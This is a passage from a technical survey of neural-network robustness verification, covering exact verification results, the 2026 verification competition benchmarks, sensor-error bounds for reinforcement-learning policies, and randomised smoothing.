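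| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Digits ruled out | Average time | Error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained with proven bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Large convolutional, trained with proven bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Two layers of 200, trained on attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
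| One layer of 500, trained with a different proven bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |

The total number of ReLUs predicts verification time poorly. The slowest network to verify has 500 ReLUs and the second slowest has 4,804, while the network with 48,064 took 46 seconds. Verification time is more closely related to the number of unstable ReLUs and the number of digits the solver cannot rule out. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one trained on adversarial examples took almost 40 times as long.

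Tjeng and colleagues also showed that a small change to a trained network can make it much easier to verify. In the 500-unit network, they set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, and rescaled the rest. The share of timeouts fell from 16.5% to 3.2%, and the highest possible error at radius 0.1 fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. The error on undisturbed images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. Most of the apparent improvement came from the solver timing out less often, since the share of images with a known counterexample rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%.

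The best-known figure from this work, more than 100,000 ReLUs, is for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs rather than digits. That network has 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of the images at a radius of 8/255. But the network misclassifies 72.93% of the unperturbed images, which leaves about 27% that need a proof or a search. On average, fewer than 2% of its ReLUs were unstable.

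### What an attack misses

Exact results also show how well attacks work. Tjeng and colleagues compared projected gradient descent with the exact count on four networks with the small convolutional architecture, each trained for a different radius. The table leaves out images that the networks misclassify without any disturbance, since those need no attack, and gives the rest as a share of the whole test set.

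| Radius | Images the attack flipped | Images that can be flipped | Share the attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.22% | 2.49% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 5.31% | 6.45% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.30% | 14.39% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 13.09% | 22.85% | 43% |

At a radius of 0.4, the attack missed more than two in five of the images it could have flipped. Tjeng and colleagues explain this by grouping the images by their exact radius. The attack starts from a random point in the permitted region and moves downhill, so it succeeds only if that path leads to a counterexample. Many starting points lead to one when the image's exact radius is far below the limit, but few do when it is just below, and the success rate drops sharply. They used one random start per image, and repeated starts would find more counterexamples.

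Someone could train a network so that many images have their nearest counterexample just inside the limit. The network would then look robust under attack even though it isn't.

### How radii differ between images

Counting failures at one radius requires only a yes or no for each image. Tjeng and colleagues also computed exact distances for 100 MNIST images, on small networks with 20 units per hidden layer and no special training. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest input that the network classifies as one chosen wrong digit. The pointwise radius is the smallest such distance over all nine wrong digits, so these distances somewhat overstate the radii.

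In the infinity norm, the solver was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, although the times for Reluplex come from another paper. The best lower limit from faster, incomplete methods was less than half the true average, so these methods might prove a network robust only to perturbations of 0.05 when it withstands 0.1. The gap was larger for deeper networks.

An average conceals the spread, and for safety the low end matters most. The 2017 table gives a first impression of it, because a proof at one δ and a counterexample at another enclose an image's radius:

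| Class of image | 100 hidden units | 200 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| "0" | at least 0.1 | at least 0.05 |
| "1" | 0.025 to 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.05 |
| "2" | not tested | at least 0.025 |
| "3" | 0.05 to 0.075 | at most 0.025 |
| "4" | not tested | at least 0.025 |
| "8" | 0.05 to 0.075 | not tested |

On each network, the "0" has at least twice the radius of the most fragile image, but there are too few images to generalize about 0s. A network-wide bound can't exceed the radius of any image it covers, so the "3" on the larger network limits Φ₃ to at most 0.025 for every confidence ratio that the image meets.

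The exact count at radius 0.1 shows the low end of the range of radii for a full test set. On the small convolutional network trained with proven bounds, 1.89% of the images are misclassified without any disturbance, 2.49% have a radius of at most 0.1, and the other 95.62% stay correctly classified under every disturbance up to that size. The exact radii of this majority are harder to determine. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of unstable ReLUs in this network jumps once the permitted disturbance exceeds 0.102, just beyond the 0.1 for which it was trained. Two other networks they examined showed no such jump. Training with proven bounds seems to have kept the ReLUs stable only up to about the disturbance size used in training, so the radii of the most robust images would take the most computation to find.

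The solver's effort varies between images even more than the radii do. For the small convolutional network trained on attacks, the solver settled at least half the images without branching, but one image in 20 needed 3,529 branches or more, and the worst needed 50,360. A published distribution of radii is therefore hard to interpret if it leaves out the images that timed out. Elsaleh and colleagues, for instance, could determine the radius for fewer than one in five of their MNIST images. A histogram of those radii would probably describe the images that are easy to search, which may not resemble the rest. Plotting a range for each unfinished image, from the largest proven radius to the distance of the nearest known counterexample, would avoid this problem.

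### The CORA benchmark

The 2026 competition included digits in a benchmark from the developers of CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich. They argue that taking several days to verify each question is hard to justify, so they set short time limits. Ladner and colleagues list 180 questions with a total time limit of 1.5 hours, an average of 30 seconds each.

The benchmark has one architecture, with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs. That makes 1,750 ReLUs, compared with 200 units in the larger of the two 2017 networks. The CORA team trained it on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with three methods for each, which makes nine networks:

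- Standard training, also called point training, corrects the network's errors on the training images themselves.
- Interval bound propagation passes a range around each image through the network during training and penalises the worst output the range allows.
- Set-based training does something similar with zonotopes. These are symmetric shapes that, unlike a box of separate ranges, can record that two units rise and fall together.

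The second and third methods are meant to make the network more robust and easier to verify.

The verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck tied for first place. Each proved 25 properties, found 127 counterexamples and left 28 properties undecided. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided or wrong |
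|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Vibecheck | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| NeuralSAT | 24 | 127 | 29 |
| SuperSimple | 21 | 126 | 33 |
| CORA | 21 | 119 | 40 |
| nnenum | 21 | 1 | 158 |

At least 71% of the questions have a counterexample, so a tool's score depends mostly on how well its attack finds them. nnenum proved as many properties as CORA but found only one counterexample and settled 12% of the questions. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry with no branch and bound, settled 82%, more than the verifier from the team that proposed the benchmark.

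Branch and bound and the other refinements in the leading tools added only four proofs to SuperSimple's 21. The short time limit may explain this small gain as much as the networks do, because 30 seconds per question leaves little time for a search through thousands of branches to help. Each of the 28 undecided questions might be provable or refutable.

The results also give little information about digits in particular, or about which training method works best, because Ladner and colleagues report one total for all nine networks. The 25 proofs could be concentrated in a few of them. The benchmark would allow a closer comparison, since it has 60 properties for 180 questions, an average of three networks per property. Splitting the totals by dataset and training method would show whether most of the proofs were for networks trained with the two robust methods.

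## Simulated robot and highway manoeuvres

Cheng and colleagues computed Φ_m only for networks that play two simple games. Φ_m is the bound for all inputs that favour class m by a ratio of at least α. In these games, the classes are manoeuvres and the inputs are sensor readings, so a disturbance represents sensor error.

The game of apples and poison, with its 27 distance readings, comes from Stanford's *ConvNetJS Deep Q Learning Demo*. The sensors have a maximum range, and each of the agent's five actions turns it by a different angle.

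The other game simulates a seven-lane highway with 20 vehicles. *DeepTraffic* (Fridman, Terwilliger and Jenik, 2018) describes the network's input as a grid of cells around its car, where each occupied cell holds the speed of the vehicle in it. The network's goal is to drive as fast as possible, and it can accelerate, brake, change lane to the left or right, or do nothing. A separate safety system blocks dangerous lane changes and slows the car behind slower traffic, so a bad decision reduces the car's speed but doesn't cause a crash.

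In both games, the network normally uses Q-learning. It gives each action a score, called a Q-value, that estimates the future reward from taking that action. Cheng and colleagues treat these scores like the class scores of an image classifier. They number the actions but don't name them.

| Network | Action | α | Φ_m | Φ_m / ln α | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 27 inputs, 15 hidden units | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1537 | 1.61 | 0.4 s |
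| Agent, 27 inputs, 15 hidden units | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3006 | 1.65 | 0.3 s |
| Agent, 27 inputs, 15 hidden units | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7666 | 1.89 | 0.1 s |
| Agent, 27 inputs, 15 hidden units | 0 | 1.7 | 1.2730 | 2.40 | 0.1 s |
| Agent, 27 inputs, 15 hidden units | 3 | 1.3 | 0.6904 | 2.63 | 1.5 s |
| DeepTraffic, 30 inputs, 70 hidden units | 0 | 4.02 | 11.35 | 8.15 | 422 s |
| DeepTraffic, 30 inputs, 70 hidden units | 3 | 78.03 | 69.91 | 16.05 | 86 s |
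| DeepTraffic, 45 inputs, 70 hidden units | 2 | 13.53 | 7.62 | 2.93 | 124 s |
| DeepTraffic, 60 inputs, 70 hidden units | 2 | 2.27 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 2,247 s |

The agent problems ran on 12 threads and the DeepTraffic problems on 360. The slowest DeepTraffic problem could therefore have used up to 225 thread-hours, even though its network had only 70 hidden units.

A network's bound is the smallest of its five class bounds. Cheng and colleagues list at most two classes per network, so the table doesn't contain a bound for any whole network. For example, we know only that the agent network's bound at α = 1.1 is at most 0.1537.

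### What α does to the bound

Let L be the most that the gap between two actions' scores can change when one input changes by 1. A disturbance whose changes add up to t can then shift the gap by at most L × t. Every qualifying input starts with a gap of at least ln α, so no other action's score can reach the top score until t is at least ln α / L. Φ_m must therefore be at least ln α / L. If L = 0.5 and α = 1.5, this lower bound is 0.81.

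Once Φ_m is known, the same inequality gives a lower bound of ln α / Φ_m on the network's L. For the agent at α = 1.1, this bound is 0.62.

For the agent's action 0, Φ_m / ln α rises from 1.61 to 2.40 as α increases, with most of the rise at the highest values of α. The ratio would be constant if the network were linear and its inputs had no limits. Each extra unit of ln α adds 1.69 to the bound between α = 1.1 and α = 1.2, compared with 4.05 between 1.5 and 1.7. The scores probably change fastest close to the border between actions. At a low α, the solver can choose a starting point from which the scores change quickly all the way to the border, while a higher α forces it to start further away, where they change more slowly. Limits on the inputs may also contribute, because once the most influential reading reaches its limit, the solver has to change less influential ones.

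The agent's bound for action 0 grows eightfold between α = 1.1 and α = 1.7, although the network is the same, so bounds at different α can't be ranked. Raising α only removes inputs and so can't lower Φ_m, which means Φ₀ at α = 1.3 lies between 0.3006 and 0.7666. The bound for action 3, 0.6904, falls inside that range, so the range doesn't show which action is more robust. If the ratio for action 0 stays between 1.65 and 1.89, Φ₀ is about 0.43 to 0.50 and action 3 is more robust, but this is an interpolation and doesn't prove the ranking.

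The DeepTraffic rows are harder still to compare. The largest bound is 86 times the smallest. Dividing by ln α reduces the ratio to 16, but the agent results show that this doesn't fully remove the effect of α. The two rows also differ in action and grid size.

A high α also leaves few inputs for the bound to cover. With five actions, a ratio of α guarantees that the chosen action has a softmax probability of at least α / (α + 4). This minimum is 0.22 at α = 1.1, barely above the 0.2 of an even split, and 0.95 at α = 78.03. Cheng and colleagues sometimes set α close to the highest value an action can reach, and values as precise as 78.0305 suggest that they did so here. They don't list the maxima, so readers can't tell how much of the input space each DeepTraffic bound covers.

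For a network trained by Q-learning, it is more natural to read ln α as a margin in expected reward. At α = 1.7, the network's estimate of expected reward is at least 0.53 higher for the chosen action than for any other. The probabilities themselves mean little because they depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubled every reward, an ideally trained network would double its scores and still choose the same actions, but the agent's bound of 0.3006 would correspond to α = 1.44 instead of 1.2.

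*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) instead sets a minimum probability for the top class. This is easier to interpret for an ordinary classifier, but the method has to approximate softmax, and the error grows with the number of outputs. It also handles only two to five outputs. The ratio used by Cheng and colleagues avoids both problems.

### Units and input ranges

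Cheng and colleagues don't give the scale of the readings, so a bound of 0.1537 can't be converted into an error for a real sensor. If the agent's distances run from 0 to 1, one reading could be off by 15% of its range, or all 27 by 0.57% each. If the distances are in pixels, the bound allows a total error of less than a sixth of a pixel.

A DeepTraffic bound of 69.91 implies that the inputs use a wider scale than 0 to 1, unless the solver let disturbed readings leave their range. Thirty inputs between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 30 in total. The scale is most likely miles per hour, because the cells hold speeds.

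Whether the most robust-looking result, a bound of 69.91, covers one car missed by the sensors depends on the value given to empty cells, which Cheng and colleagues don't state. The documentation for MIT Deep Learning's *DeepTraffic* gives empty cells a value of 80 mph, and Fridman and colleagues start the other cars at 65 mph. If the sensors missed such a car, each of the four cells it occupied would be wrong by 15, for a total error of 60. The bound of 69.91 would cover this, but the bound of 11.35 wouldn't cover the error in even one cell. However, Fridman and colleagues give empty cells a value of 0, which would make the total error 260, far more than any bound in the table.

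### The bound as a sensor contract

Cheng and colleagues propose a contract in which the robustness bound is the limit on sensor error, which would let the network and sensor teams work separately. The idea is sound, but the published bounds can't be used in such a contract.

The main obstacle is the choice of k = 2, because a car carries out only its top-ranked manoeuvre. An error within the published bound could still change "accelerate" to "brake". A useful contract needs k = 1, which gives an equal or smaller bound.

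Another difficulty is that the confidence condition applies to the undisturbed reading, which the controller never receives. With k = 1, treating the received reading as the original and the true reading as the disturbed one solves this. If the network's scores for the received reading favour action m by a ratio of at least α, and the total error is below Φ_m, the network would also have chosen m for the true reading. The controller can check the ratio at every step from scores it has already computed.

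The designers would still have to choose α. A low value lets most readings pass the check but permits only a small total error. For the agent's action 0, lowering α from 1.7 to 1.1 cuts the permitted total from 1.27 to 0.15. If all 27 readings can be wrong at once, the lower total allows an error of only 0.0057 in each. This limit is safe but probably much too strict, since the worst disturbance of a given total is unlikely to be spread evenly. Sensor makers usually specify errors for each sensor separately, so a bound computed in the infinity norm, or with a different limit for each input, would be more practical than a bound on the total.

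Even a contract that met all these conditions would guarantee only that the network makes the same decision as it would from the true reading, and that decision could be a bad one. When a reading fails the confidence check, the robot still has to act, but the contract doesn't specify how.

### Choosing an action under sensor error

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) present CARRL, a method for choosing actions when sensor readings may be wrong, in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. CARRL takes the size of the sensor error as given. At every step, it computes a guaranteed lower limit on each action's Q-value over all the true states the reading could correspond to, then picks the action with the highest lower limit.

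Suppose a robot's network scores "straight on" at 0.8 and "turn" at 0.6. Given the possible sensor error, the score for going straight could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the score for turning from 0.5 to 0.7. An ordinary controller goes straight, but CARRL turns because turning has the higher minimum score. No action can score above 0.9 and turning scores at least 0.5, so the regret, meaning how much worse turning is than the best action for the true state, is at most 0.4.

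The lower limits come from an earlier form of linear bound propagation than the one α,β-CROWN uses. Everett and colleagues give every input its own error limit. A robot may have an exact value for its own size but only a rough estimate of a pedestrian's position, and a single limit for both would make the robot needlessly cautious.

Many sensors have Gaussian errors, which have no maximum. For these sensors, Everett and colleagues suggest a limit of two standard deviations, which designers can take from the datasheet, and describe the result as holding with 95% confidence. That confidence level is right for one reading. If the errors are independent, two readings both stay within their limits about 91% of the time, and 27 readings all do so only about 28% of the time. A robot with many sensors would need wider limits to keep the same confidence.

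CARRL was tested in a simulation where a robot moving at 1 metre per second had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The network had two layers of 64 units and chose among 11 headings. Only the other agent's two position coordinates were uncertain. Larger error limits reduced collisions under both random noise and deliberately misleading readings. The average reward also rose until the limit reached about 0.1, but dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal.

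Looser bounds only partly explain this excessive caution. Everett and colleagues also note that very cautious actions take the robot into situations its training didn't cover, where the Q-values are unreliable. CARRL's guarantee depends on those values. It covers what the network could predict within the error limits, but that prediction may be wrong.

Everett and colleagues repeated the test with a slower linear-programming method that gives more precise bounds, and for error limits below 0.1 both methods chose the same action more than 99% of the time. CARRL needed 1.85 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a robot, compared with 0.30 for the plain network. The hardest Φ_m took Cheng and colleagues 37 minutes on 360 threads, but the tasks differ greatly, since CARRL handles one reading at a time with two uncertain inputs, while Φ_m covers every qualifying reading at once.

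*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, a 2026 paper on driving, uses the name CARRL for an unrelated method. The method trains a policy to turn left across traffic, using a simulated adversary during training.

### Later work on decisions and rewards

For a robot, it's often enough to rule out the dangerous actions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle ahead, which may turn left or right but must not go forward. The verifier must prove that, for every reading within the sensor error, at least one of the turns scores higher than "forward". The decision can switch between left and right without violating this property, so the property can hold at larger errors than one that requires the same action for every reading. It also needs no confidence ratio, but someone has to specify which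 actions are unsafe in which situations.

Marzari and colleagues consider checks of single decisions the most mature way to verify such policies, because ordinary network verifiers can perform them. When a full proof is too slow, a 2025 method called PT-LiRPA bounds the probability of an unsafe action without assuming a particular noise distribution. Neither approach covers errors that build up over many steps, because checking for those requires a model of the robot and its surroundings.

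He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, apply single-decision checks to a wheeled robot whose actions are continuous. For each state they compute an enclosure of all the actions the network could choose within the sensor error. Their safety rate is the share of tested states in which this whole enclosure stays within set safety margins. They compare their own training method, VIA, which penalises the worst outcomes more than the average, with six others. These are four of the seven:

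| Training method | Collisions | Average cost | Verified safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |
| TD3 | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% |
| RCPO | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |

The cost counts the steps the robot spends too close to an obstacle. RCPO has the lowest cost but not the highest safety rate, and He and colleagues conclude that verification reveals risks that average cost does not show. The evidence for this is weak, because the costs of RCPO and VIA differ by 0.35 and each has a spread of about 1.5. The safety rate can also be misleading, since TD3 has a higher rate than RCPO but collided almost four times as often. This is probably because most states in a run are easy, so a few dangerous ones hardly affect the average. In runs that ended in a collision, TD3's safety rate was 85.2% and RCPO's was 91.7%, which fits the collision figures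 better.

Other researchers certify the reward a policy collects over a whole run. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) trace this work to methods that add Gaussian noise to the readings and average over it, which limits how fast the scores can change. One of these, CROP (2022), uses this limit and the top action's lead over the runner-up to calculate a radius within which the action can't change. The reasoning resembles the ln α / L argument, except that the added noise fixes the steepness in advance. The guarantee applies to the policy with added noise, which may perform worse than the original.

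Li and colleagues extend these certificates to a measure that penalises variable rewards as well as low ones. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed rewards than policies trained for the average alone, especially under large disturbances. Too much risk aversion brought the guarantee back down, much as large error limits did for CARRL. Li and colleagues' disturbance budget covers the whole run, so it can't be compared directly with a sensor's error limit at one moment. In the 2-norm, for example, an adversary that spreads the budget evenly over 100 steps can use only a tenth of it at each step.

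*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) comes closest to the contract Cheng and colleagues proposed. It describes a sensor by the probability of each observation in each state, and looks for the largest deviation from those probabilities at which the policy's expected reward is guaranteed to stay above a chosen threshold. The worst-case reward never rises as the permitted deviation grows, so a bisection search can find the limit. This would give sensor designers a tolerance based on how well the robot does its task, and the robot's individual decisions could change as long as the expected reward stayed above the threshold.

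## Large images, transformers and object detectors

The robot and highway networks have at most 60 inputs, while a network that classifies ImageNet photographs in their usual format has 150,528. Four sets in the 2026 competition use larger images, less common types of network, or both. The table gives the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, as Ladner and colleagues list them.

| Set | Parameters | Inputs | Disturbance | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
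|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | one pixel to all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 1/255 on every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Reduced YOLO detector | not given | 8,112 | size not given | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Binarised traffic-sign networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 1 to 15 on every pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

More questions remained unresolved for the transformers than for any other networks. None remained for VGG-16, although it has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. This is partly because of how the questions were chosen and partly because of how each network computes its output.

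### VGG-16 and the number of disturbed pixels

VGG-16 is a 2014 classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. About 124 million of its parameters are in the last three layers, which contain only about 8,000 ReLUs. The convolutional layers before them have far fewer parameters but about 13.5 million ReLUs, so most of the computation needed to bound the network is in those layers.

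Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the 18 questions. In each question, a random selection of pixels in one photograph can vary, from a single pixel up to all 150,528 (counting each colour value as a pixel).

Verifying robustness to changes in one pixel is a small problem, even in a large network. The first layer applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million ReLUs. The others have exact, known values. The change can affect more ReLUs in later layers, but if only one colour value varies, the permitted images still form a line segment, so the output depends on a single number.

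The proof shows only that a fault in one pixel, whose position is known in advance, does not change the classification. To show the same for a fault in any one colour value, a verifier would need 150,528 such proofs for the same photograph.

Ladner and colleagues don't list the number of disturbed pixels or the radius for each question. Their run times, however, fall into two clear groups:

| Questions | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
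|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 | 9–26 s | 35–36 s | 35–59 s | 46–63 s |
| Last 3 | 1,051–1,103 s | one proof, 1,059 s | no proofs | no proofs |

The last three questions probably let many more pixels vary. If so, the 15 quick proofs provide little evidence about whole-image disturbances, and the evidence about those comes from only three photographs. Even these three are hard to interpret without the radius, because a proof that lets every pixel change, but only by a tiny fraction of a brightness step, would be correct but of no practical use.

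The time limits average 20 minutes per question, so α,β-CROWN probably finished the slow proofs with only a minute or two to spare. At 18 minutes each, checking 10,000 test images would take about four months on one machine. Several other tools solved none of the questions. The developers of ACT, nnenum and NNV list VGG-16 among the sets they entered, but none of these tools appears in the VGG-16 results, which leave out tools that timed out on every question.

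### Why attention is harder to bound than a ReLU

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its attention layers then combine information from different patches:

- For each patch, the layer computes three lists of weighted sums, called the query, the key and the value.
- It multiplies one patch's query by another patch's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is a score for how much the first patch should draw on the second.
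- Softmax turns each patch's scores into weights that add up to 1.
- The patch's new representation is the average of all the values, using these weights.

A disturbance to the input changes an attention layer's queries, keys and values together, so the layer multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas a ReLU network multiplies uncertain numbers only by fixed weights.

Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The tightest linear lower limits on their product are x + y − 1 and −x − y − 1. At x = y = 0, the product is 0, but both lower limits equal −1 and the corresponding upper limits equal 1. In general, the largest error is a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges.

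Splitting helps less with a product than with a ReLU. Splitting a ReLU leaves two exactly linear cases, but splitting the range of x at 0 only reduces the largest error in the product from 1 to 0.5, and splitting x again reduces it to 0.25. The error never reaches zero, so the verifier has to keep splitting until the error is smaller than the correct class's lead.

Treating x and y as independent adds a further error, because queries and keys are computed from the same pixels and tend to change together. In the extreme case where x always equals y, the product is a square and can't be negative, but the limits above still include −1.

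Softmax introduces exponentials and a division. If two scores each lie between −1 and 1, their exponentials lie between 0.37 and 2.72, and the sum of the exponentials lies between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing the first range by the second gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, though no weight can exceed 1. A verifier can get the true range, 0.12 to 0.88, by rewriting the first weight as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores.

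Even then, giving each weight its own range ignores the fact that the weights add up to 1. If both patches have the value 1, their weighted average is always 1, but two independent weights between 0.12 and 0.88 allow anything from 0.24 to 1.76. These errors enter the next layer, where attention multiplies them again.

α,β-CROWN handles such functions with a method called GenBaB, which extends branch and bound beyond ReLUs by splitting the range of a number that enters a nonlinear function.

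### Two small transformers

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer benchmark and simplified the networks to make them verifiable. One network has two layers and cuts each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation, because batch normalisation is a fixed linear step after training. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the current image, so the verifier would have to bound another division.

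The two networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of undisturbed images correctly. CNN-7, the convolutional network discussed in the first section, has a higher certified accuracy, 66.04%, even at twice the radius. The benchmark shows that verifiers can handle attention, but not yet in a network accurate enough that anyone would choose it for this task.

The team also removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and images that basic bound propagation could easily verify. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network and set a time limit of 100 seconds. The 123 proofs out of 200 are therefore a success rate on problems of intermediate difficulty and can't be converted into certified accuracy.

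α,β-CROWN did not have the highest score:

| Tool | Proofs out of 200 |
|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| Vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

ACT's result needs independent checking before anyone relies on it. ACT took between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on every question, while α,β-CROWN took from just over a second to more than a minute and timed out 77 times. ACT was also much weaker on the competition's CIFAR-100 networks, where it proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. On two other benchmarks, the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers in total that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

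Because of the filtering, the set contains few if any questions with a known counterexample, so it may not expose an unsound verifier, as the α,β-CROWN team point out. A program that returned "holds" every time would also have scored 200. The attack was thorough, so most of the properties may well be true, but that would not make ACT's proofs valid. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are a safer measure of what tools can currently do.

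### What the detector proofs cover

YOLO is a family of object detectors, which mark the objects in an image with boxes and name them. The benchmark uses a version of YOLOv2 in which a much smaller network replaces the main image-processing part. This version takes a 52-by-52 colour image and divides it into a 13-by-13 grid. For each cell it outputs five boxes, 845 in total, each with a position, a confidence score and class scores.

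The property holds if, for every permitted disturbance, at least one box still predicts the same object with a confidence above a preset threshold. The box can differ between disturbances. For example, one box may detect a car under some disturbances and a neighbouring box under the rest.

This requirement is much weaker than correct detection. It allows the network to report objects that aren't there. It applies to the raw output, before the usual step that removes overlapping boxes. The published description mentions the object and the confidence but not the position, so the box may not fit the object well.

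The wording also makes a proof easier to find. In a classifier the correct class must score higher than every other class, but here one reliable box out of 845 is enough. If the threshold is 0.5 and one correct box always has a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, the verifier can ignore the others. A proof is harder when every box can fail on some input, because the verifier must then show that they never all fail on the same input.

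α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, most of them in just over two seconds. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64, PyRAT proved 50, and SuperSimple proved eight. No tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues don't state the size of the disturbance, so these proofs don't give a resilience bound that an engineer could use.

Proofs require a lot of computation when the input is very large, but a large input doesn't necessarily protect a network from attack. In CCTSDB-YOLO, another detector benchmark in the competition's extended track, only two inputs effectively vary, and four tools settled all 39 questions, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples. A set from Collins Aerospace in the same track has 1.2 million inputs, and four tools found counterexamples for all six of its questions.

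### Traffic signs and binarised networks

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed a set of three networks that recognise 43 classes of German road signs. The networks are binarised, meaning that most or all weights, and many of the values passed between layers, are either −1 or 1. They need little memory and energy, which makes them attractive for cars. Two of them classify more than 95% of ordinary German test images correctly, and the third, which has only binary parameters, classifies 81.54% correctly.

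Binarisation makes a proof harder because it turns small uncertainties into large ones. If the sum entering a ReLU lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the output lies between 0 and 0.01. A binarised unit with the same sum outputs −1 or 1. If a unit in the next layer adds the outputs of ten units that are uncertain in this way, they contribute between −10 and 10 to its sum.

Binarisation also makes attacks harder. Projected gradient descent relies on small changes to the input, but a small change usually has no effect on a binarised unit and occasionally flips it. The tools therefore differed widely in how many counterexamples they found. α,β-CROWN found them for 36 of the 45 questions, Vibecheck for 22 and PyRAT for one. None of the tools proved any property.

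The 45 questions come from three images for each network and five infinity-norm radii for each image: 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently in brightness steps out of 255. Ladner and colleagues number the questions without naming the radius, but the numbering falls into nine groups of five. α,β-CROWN's times never rise from the second question in a group to the fifth, as one would expect if each group begins with the smallest radius.

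On that reading, eight of the nine open questions have a radius of 1 and the other a radius of 3. One image would then have a pointwise radius of at most 1, seven of at most 3, and one of at most 5. Nobody has proved a lower limit for any of these pointwise radii. A network can therefore classify ordinary road signs with high accuracy and still change its classification after a disturbance that a driver would hardly notice.

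### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one without bounding the network's layers. The new classifier takes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, classifies each copy with the original network, and returns the most common answer. CROP, the method for robot policies described in the previous section, also averages over noise.

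Let p_A be the probability that the network gives the winning class A for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier returns A for every disturbance whose 2-norm is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, a simpler and more cautious version is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which applies when p_A is above one half.

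For example, suppose σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph "dog". The true probability could be slightly below 0.9, so the method uses a statistical lower limit, which is about 0.89 at 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23, which gives a radius of about 0.61.

The formula comes from bounding how quickly a disturbance could reduce the share of votes for "dog". The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a disturbance moves the whole cloud. In the worst case consistent with a share of 0.89, a flat border separates "dog" from the other classes and cuts off the 11% of the cloud furthest in the direction of movement. That border is 1.23 standard deviations, or 0.61, from the centre. A disturbance of 0.3 would then reduce the share to about 0.73, and one of 0.61 would reduce it to half. The share cannot fall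 faster than this, whatever happens inside the network.

Randomized smoothing works at ImageNet scale because it only needs the network's predictions. The number of ReLUs and the type of layer don't matter, so a transformer needs no special treatment. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a 2-norm radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier.

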